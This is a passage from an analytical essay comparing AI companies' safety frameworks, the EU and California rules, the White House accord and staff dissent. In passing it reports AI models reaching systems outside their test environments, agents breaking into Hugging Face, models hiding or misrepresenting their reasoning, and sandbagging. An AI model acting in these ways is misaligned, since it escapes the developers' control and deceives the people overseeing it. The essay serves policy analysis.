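| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Research only | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI research done by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes | Research only, in part | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | No | Yes |

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's research categories cover parts of this problem, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

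Only two of the six domains have thresholds from all three companies. The companies differ most over persuasion and cyberattack, and the history of their frameworks explains some of the disagreement.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would handle it through measures including its published rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. It did not keep persuasion even as a research category. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided on the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

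Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Both companies could read the same research and had the same difficulty measuring persuasion, so neither factor explains why they moved in opposite directions. OpenAI may have thought rules about political use would work better than a capability threshold. Its staff may also have held different beliefs about persuasion, as a cultural explanation would predict, but the published reasons don't show what they believed.

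OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. This framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore has one list of threats based on its own criteria and another based partly on what lawmakers asked for.

### Cyberattack

When Anthropic dropped cyberattack from its policy in February 2026, it described the new version in the changelog as a comprehensive rewrite and did not explain the omission. It may have dropped the threat because, as it argued in its risk report that month, robust defenses against biological weapons are hard to build, whereas defenders can do more about cyberattacks.

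The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattack out of its main threat models, but accepts that such an attack may not be catastrophic enough on its own. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the rules Anthropic has proposed to governments for all leading developers, which list offensive cyber operations as one of four priority risks, along with biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic may think that it already handles cyberattack elsewhere, but be less sure that its competitors do.

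OpenAI kept the domain, and by September 2026 it had a model, Astra, that reached the top threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework the month before.

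Astra makes Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks from its policy harder to defend. A single cyberattack may do less damage than a pandemic, but a model that can attack systems without human help could carry out many attacks at once. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but its risk reports only have to cover the domains in its policy, so they can leave out cyberattacks.

### Threats from the models themselves

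In its first policy, Anthropic set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 it reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. It explained that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. This is an unusually frank account of starting to prepare before having a settled threat model.

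Anthropic at first dealt with misalignment mainly through a threshold for automated AI research. Once a model could do enough research by itself to cross the threshold, the company would have to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage whether or not a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, its new policy made misalignment a separate domain. The worry is that a model with wide access inside an AI company could tamper with safety research or the training of later models.

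OpenAI replaced its model autonomy category with a narrower tracked category, AI self-improvement, and moved several related threats to its research list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyberattack was the only tracked category in which a high score triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that was dangerous in some other way might therefore not have triggered them.

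### AI research done by AI

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because rapid progress could outpace its ability to assess new dangers. It had redefined the threshold four times by July 2026. Under the current version, a model can cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

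Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase. Two such years make an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the threshold would require about that much in a single year. Doubling every researcher's output might not be enough, because other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, can slow research.

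In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress steady. The earlier wording had left this case open. Anthropic excluded it because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

If the July change was meant to avoid crossing the threshold, it failed, because Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 that bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be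 true, since the filing's decision does not rest on current models. A company that waited for a released model to meet the threshold would be acting late, but a threshold that depends on a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check.

### Weapons that need scarce materials

Anthropic and OpenAI have given radiological and nuclear weapons less attention. OpenAI moved them to its research list in April 2025. Anthropic left them out of its February 2026 report because access to materials limits those weapons more than knowledge does, and a chatbot mainly supplies knowledge. Anthropic still works on nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy.

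This is the clearest case of a company narrowing its list by thinking through the threat model. The company identified the step at which an attacker would get stuck and considered whether AI would help with it. Its conclusion could still be wrong, for instance if AI helped smugglers find material, but a critic would know which step to examine.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, measures twelve companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published a quotation and a reason, along with a suggestion for improvement.

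Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, and they call this score the peer ceiling.

Risk identification, which covers the choice of threats, had a median score of 16 percent and a ceiling of 47 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They rely on categories fixed in advance and don't explain how they would discover a new one. This is a serious weakness because it is hard for a company to notice threats it has left out. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use their models and consulting experts in other fields. If so, many companies do this without committing to it in their frameworks.

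The study has limits, and its authors acknowledge the main ones. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and scoring involved judgment. The criteria also come from a framework that one of the authors had helped propose, so a company that manages risk in a different but sensible way could score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The comparison between companies is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a score of 18 percent is hard to interpret without agreement on what a good framework contains.

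### Why the lists are so similar

METR reviewed the same twelve companies' policies and found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In its table, eleven companies cover biological weapons in some form, ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list persuasion or manipulation.

Even the details of the frameworks can be similar. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons refers to people with an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI's refers to "novice" actors with a basic technical background, and the one used by G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with introductory experience in biology. But companies measure the added danger differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

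The companies may agree because they are looking at the same evidence. Pandemics have killed millions of people, and criminals and governments already carry out cyberattacks, so any competent planner might rank both threats near the top. Companies also share advisers. Anthropic developed its biological threat model with help from Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop that the Frontier Model Forum organized. When eleven companies agree after talking to many of the same people, their agreement is much weaker evidence than eleven independent judgments would be.

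Copying explains part of the format of safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, hoping that others would draw on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. A company that had never thought about catastrophic risk could meet that promise fastest by starting from a competitor's document. But copying doesn't explain why Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, or why Anthropic dropped cyberattack while its main rivals kept it.

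Companies may also favor threats they can measure. OpenAI makes measurability an explicit condition. Anthropic is concerned about automated research in several fields, including energy and weapons, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Nuclear planners favored blast over fire for a similar reason.

Ease of measurement can't be the whole explanation either. Cyber skills are among the easiest dangerous abilities to test, since a model either breaks into a system or doesn't, yet Anthropic removed them. It gave misalignment its own domain just as its tests were becoming less conclusive. Misalignment takes up more than a third of the 186 pages in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Page counts are a poor measure of how many staff work on a subject, but a company that worked only on what it could measure would probably have written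 less about misalignment.

Biological weapons and cyberattack appear on nearly every list, and the best explanation is that companies rely on the same evidence and advisers. Copying explains why the documents have the same structure. Once a company recognizes a threat, measurement seems to matter most in whether the threat gets a threshold or stays on a research list.

### Do frameworks promise too much?

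The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI, objects that the frameworks imply unjustified confidence. Setting a threshold implies that the company will know when a model reaches it and will have a working safeguard. If neither is true, the framework makes a dangerous project look well managed.

Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how wide a safety margin it needed below a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its current policy no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models will require, because a fixed list had proved too rigid. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. With this change,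 Anthropic is more honest about what it knows, but outsiders have less to hold it to.

Replacing fixed safeguards with arguments helps only if the arguments are good. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. Its evidence included a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating. This criticism does not show that the risk was high, but it supports MIRI's point about confidence. It also shows that publishing a framework lets outsiders criticize a company's arguments.

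### Do they replace better methods?

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and her co-authors say that AI companies' frameworks replace established safety methods with weaker ones of the companies' own. In aviation, for example, a manufacturer has to show that a failure likely to destroy an aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies rarely say what probability of disaster they would accept. In the SaferAI study, all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

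The Frontier Model Forum replies that AI differs from those industries because a general-purpose model has countless uses and almost no record of catastrophes, while an aircraft has one purpose and a long record of component failures. Many of the threats also involve people deliberately trying to cause harm, which failure rates don't capture. The forum says that frameworks use methods from nuclear power and aviation where possible and rely more on expert judgment elsewhere.

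This is a good answer about probabilities but a poor one about management. Any figure for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would be mostly guesswork, and a false number could do more harm than admitting "we don't know". But a company needs no accident statistics to appoint a senior risk officer or have its own auditors check whether staff followed the rules. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Khlaaf and co-authors are most persuasive about the parts of safety management that AI companies could have adopted without new science.

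### Should competitors' behavior count?

Some frameworks let a company take its rivals' safeguards into account. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry-wide standard if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development.

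Anthropic does commit to delaying in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them. Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it might still pause then, but it doesn't promise to.

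*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, accepts part of the argument and favors honesty about these constraints over commitments that a company would not keep. But it warns that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The SaferAI researchers share the concern that comparisons with competitors could lower standards across the industry.

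The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual loosening "risk creep", and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. If companies allow any new model that adds no more than 10 percent to existing risk, ten models that each add the full 10 percent would raise the total to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this. The forum objects that fixed baselines could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

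The same reasoning could affect which threats stay on the list. One of the forum's criteria is that a model must add danger beyond what existing tools already pose. If those tools include competitors' models, a threat could fail this criterion once every company's model posed it, which is when the danger would be greatest.

Anthropic has two safeguards against this. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. And if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. But Anthropic's staff prepare that comparison, and they may know little about what competitors are doing in private.

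## Governments, outside evaluators and dissenting staff at AI companies

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks before any law required one. The European Union and California now have laws that refer to these frameworks, and the White House has collected promises from six companies. Some employees have also objected to how their companies handle risk. Any of these pressures could change which threats a company prepares for, but some rules only require a company to document a choice it has already made.

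### What the two laws name

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A developer can meet these duties by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four "systemic" risks that every signatory has to examine.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
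- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

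California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk more exactly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the risk must be one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

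| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same four |
| Cyberattack | Includes helping human attackers | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Manipulation | Named | Not named |
| Other threats | Company must look for them | No duty to look |
| Thresholds | Company must set measurable ones for each named risk | Company describes its own approach |

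The difference is large for cyberattacks. If a criminal gang used a chatbot to write its attack code but chose the targets itself, the attack would probably fall outside California's definition, no matter how much damage it did.

Neither law covers slow harms well. Bad medical advice that killed 2,000 people a year around the world would not meet California's definition, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The EU code lists public health among the subjects companies should consider, but a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, because weak ones give bad advice too.

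SB 53 closes one loophole in the companies' own criteria. It lets a company ignore the danger of information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a similar AI model. A company therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would give the same one.

### Looking for threats that are not on the list

Under the EU code, a company lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of past incidents and near misses. The code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power. The company then decides which risks are systemic, considering features such as how fast each harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. It must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behavior.

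*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored most companies close to zero on looking for unknown risks, so this duty addresses a real weakness. But the company makes the judgment at every step, and it could complete the process and conclude that only the four named risks matter. The EU's AI Office would then receive a description of the process and the reasons for the conclusion, which it could at least dispute.

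A company that signs must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case that a model is acceptably safe, and it must update its report if one of them occurs. These conditions resemble the signposts in RAND's planning method, but a company can make them so vague that nobody will agree one has occurred.

SB 53 does not require a comparable search. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds and outside assessments. It must follow that framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. A state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but not to the list of dangers. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one in a 2024 bill that the governor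 vetoed.

The EU code therefore changes what a company has to examine, at least for the four named risks, while SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own choices. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one violation would cost such a company less than 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. The SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and that many frameworks say the company "may consider" an action or will take it "as appropriate".

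SB 53's rules on models that companies use internally are the part of the law most likely to change what companies examine. A company's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight, and the company must regularly send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's emergency office. A company that mainly associates danger with public release would also have to consider how internal use could cause harm.

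### Which came first

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked weapons, cyberattack, model autonomy and persuasion. Nineteen months later, the EU named four very similar risks, after taking feedback from AI companies on several drafts. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". Lawmakers probably took their lists partly from the companies, so a match between a law and a framework is weak evidence that the law changed the framework.

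Manipulation is a better test because OpenAI had dropped persuasion in April 2025, three months before the final EU code named manipulation. OpenAI later included manipulation in the separate framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations, so the law very likely caused that change. It is less clear whether OpenAI's work changed. A company could respond to a regulator only by writing documents, much as the US Army responded to President Kennedy with manuals. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI ran new tests for manipulation and whether a bad result could delay a model.

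Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the final code came out. It may have been responding to the law, or it may have planned the change for its own reasons. Earlier drafts of the code had given it months to anticipate the requirement, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

Anthropic dropped cyberattack from its policy seven months after the EU named it. The policy also leaves out nuclear weapons, which both laws include. Perhaps Anthropic deals with these threats in documents written for regulators. If so, a law can add a threat to a company's paperwork without adding it to the list the company uses to set its own priorities.

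### Promises to the White House

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, the federal government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, in a voluntary arrangement described by an Associated Press story in Newsday. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

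A government that runs its own tests also chooses which threats to test for, so this arrangement could have more effect than SB 53 on what gets examined. But the details were still confidential in September, so outsiders could not tell which threats the government had chosen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president that month to publish the details.

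On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which news reports on the later deadlines list as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and a board committee oversees all three.

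The accord's wording on hacking followed reports from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The government seems to have added this threat to its list because of the companies' accidents. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the accord can't have prompted it to start.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December after meeting the administration's AI task force (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards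 for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors' job is also narrow. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could find that a filter for biological questions had been switched off, but would have no clear mandate to say that the company should have worried about manipulation instead.

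The government also can't force a company to comply with the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord creates no new legal requirements, so the task force can't easily make companies comply either. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force.

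Fear might have pushed the administration to intervene, as Posen would expect, and the American public was worried in September 2026. The Straits Times cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the administration also wanted rapid growth in AI, and the industry had political influence of a kind that Britain's air marshals lacked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, though the donation doesn't prove that anyone softened the accord in return.

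The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security requires even less. OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments signed it in November 2026, but the US government did not. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so a company can keep its promise without changing its list of threats.

The January deadline may be a small test of the accord. If Anthropic put cyberattack back into its policy around then, the accord would be one plausible cause, but so would AI models' growing skill at hacking.

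### Where outsiders get their experts

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter think regulators need insiders, much as Posen thought ministers did. In a statement published with the chapter, they said that the AI Office had hired some excellent people but needed many more, and that they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They said the existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the newest developments and working out what they meant for the office.

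They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its recruiters approach people directly, sometimes traveling to California to meet them. It hires technical staff quickly and pays them much more than the government usually does, and it has attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the institute has no regulation to enforce, while the AI Office has legal powers but too few experts. British ministers in the 1930s, by contrast, had both the authority to order more fighters and officers who knew how to use them.

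Former employees also differ from Posen's maverick, who was still serving. They can explain how an AI company tests its models and where the tests are weak, and they no longer need the company's approval to be promoted, though some may hope to return. But they have lost access to its unreleased models, and what they know will soon be out of date.

This evidence supports Posen's claim that outsiders need inside knowledge, but it doesn't show that hiring insiders leads outsiders to choose different threats. The EU's drafters had worked in industry, universities and policymaking, but still produced a list much like the one OpenAI had published in 2023. Stronger evidence that it does would be a case where an evaluator hired people from AI companies and then persuaded those companies to prepare for a threat they had left out.

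Hiring from the companies could make that less likely. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues blame the weakening of established safety standards on work "led primarily by industry technologists". They are writing mainly about military AI, and they want officials there to return to existing methods of testing whether a system is fit for its purpose. Their concern applies to civilian evaluators too, since someone who spent five years measuring how well a model answers biology questions may think that is the natural way to measure danger. The RAF had a similar problem when its own officers played the enemy in air exercises.

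An evaluator could reduce this risk by also hiring people who know the harm better than the technology, such as epidemiologists or specialists in election fraud. They would need access to the models. The EU code helps by requiring companies to give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators under criteria it publishes, and the access relates to risks it has already identified.

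### Legal protection for dissenters

Regulators also depend on employees to tell them what is happening inside a company. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions to enforce its law. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on which whistleblowers the law protects.

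SB 53 gives special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

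These protections are strong but cover few people, and they do not extend to disclosures made to journalists. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety is not covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports that a company has broken SB 53.

To be protected, a report must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines one. Suppose an employee believes the company spends too much on preparing for biological weapons and too little on preparing for manipulation. The company has probably broken no rule, and manipulation isn't on California's list. The law therefore protects this employee much less than one who reports that the company broke a promise.

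The EU code covers more people and more risks, but its protection is weaker because it mentions a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The ban would protect anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities on reasonable grounds. The code's drafters thought existing European protections had gaps, and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

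### What happened after staff objected

Jan Leike had high standing for a dissenter, having co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, so his rank had not given him control over resources. OpenAI broke up the team. In its next framework, in April 2025, the company moved several threats related to model autonomy to a research list, which was not the change he wanted.

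Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. In February 2026, Anthropic made misalignment a separate domain in its policy. This fits the idea that a company gives a threat more weight after specialists in that threat arrive. But Anthropic was already studying misalignment when Leike joined, which is probably one reason he went there, and the company attributed the policy change to the difficulty of assessing automated research.

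In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for anonymous ways to report dangers and an end to agreements that stopped staff from criticizing their employers. California enacted part of this fifteen months later in SB 53, though the law also drew on the advice of a working group that the governor had appointed. The signatories asked for the freedom to warn people, not for companies to prepare for a new threat, and no company is known to have changed the list of threats it prepares for because of the letter.

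The head of Anthropic's safeguards research resigned with a public warning in February 2026, the same month Anthropic rewrote its policy. The timing is probably a coincidence, because a company is unlikely to complete a comprehensive rewrite in a few weeks. Disagreement over the draft could have contributed to the resignation, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The warnings at OpenAI before the summer of 2026 are more troubling. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the attack that July, not when its staff raised the alarm. The staff who gave the warnings may still have influenced the rewrite by having a diagnosis ready. Nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings the executives received that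 came to nothing, so it is easy to judge them too harshly.

The latest dissent concerns unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers' most powerful models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were hard to contain in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The number of sources makes the dispute hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show what share of the staff agrees.

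Anthropic already tracks misalignment and OpenAI studies parts of it, but these employees think their companies give the threat too little weight. One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

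Both replies describe changes in safeguards and timing, which staff pressure may have helped produce. But the Hugging Face attack, the White House accord or a lawsuit by California could also have helped produce them, since all three came in the five months before the article.

Rosen would expect dissent to achieve more when it comes from people who control appointments and budgets. Some senior people share the concern. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. But a leader who wants limits for every company may be unwilling to stop alone, and several employees told Mills they feared their executives would put profit first. Since those employees are anonymous, outsiders can't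 tell whether any of them has the authority to delay a training run.

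## How AI safety researchers settle on an agenda

Researchers outside the AI companies need a salary, a model to experiment on and some reason to think their problem matters. Each of these needs can steer them toward one danger and away from another, even though they have no safety framework to follow and nobody can order them to study biological weapons. Safety researchers inside the companies face much the same influences.

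### Founding arguments

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that this reasoning locates the danger in AI itself, apart from how people use it. A researcher who accepts this reasoning has a reason to study models rather than the companies that sell them.

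*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how such ideas became a field. It traces AI safety partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and to the study of risks to humanity's survival. The ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper is a good account of how newcomers encounter these ideas, but we can't learn from it what they would have studied otherwise.

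The argument also affects what researchers count as safety work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that AI safety researchers often describe the field more narrowly, as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems.

One survey suggests that AI safety researchers can share an agenda without agreeing on a threat model. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent 135 researchers in AI safety and governance a survey about existential risk scenarios, and 75 answered. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of current opinion.

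### Money and training

Figures for the field's funding are rough. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which summarizes other people's estimates, puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. This excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It puts the workforce at about 1,100 full-time positions in 2025, 600 of them technical.

In a field that small, one funder's interests can matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, argued in a call for proposals that tests of AI capabilities were not on track for the role people expected them to play. It listed the problems it wanted solved and expected to give $200,000 to $5 million per project, over six months to two years. One grant at the top of that range would equal about 4 percent of the field's yearly philanthropic funding. Funding on that scale would probably influence a researcher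 with no strong preference between two problems.

Researchers had been complaining about poor evaluations before the funder offered to pay for better ones, so the call doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. A convincing study would compare what successful and unsuccessful applicants worked on before and after they applied. None of the funding figures above come from such a study.

Training programs may shape AI safety agendas much as promotion pathways shape which threats armed forces prepare for. EA Crux Project reports that 37 percent of one course's 2022 cohort later worked full-time in AI safety, and that programs spend $5,000 to $40,000 for each person who changes career. Anthropic's Fellows Program lasts four months and focuses on experiments. Someone with four months to produce a result has a strong reason to avoid a problem that needs two years of thinking before anyone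 can run an experiment.

AI safety researchers find their mentors, colleagues and later employers in the same small network. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

### Access to models, and ready-made tests

Companies can study versions of their models that nobody else sees. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability were the subject of 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20 percent) and 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14 percent). The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and few covered policy or harms that appear after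 release.

Access explains part of this, since alignment research often requires changing how a model learns. Commercial interest probably explains some of it too. A company can use a better-behaved model in its products, but it may find it awkward to publish a paper on the harms its released products cause. University researchers would have trouble studying those harms without the companies' records of how people use their models.

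A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, makes a problem much easier to start on. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that question benchmarks are popular because experts can write one in a short burst of effort, and it then costs little to run and produces a ranking. The institute warns that a high score doesn't mean a model could guide someone through a complicated experiment, so researchers' reliance on such questions could become one of Eden's organizational frames.

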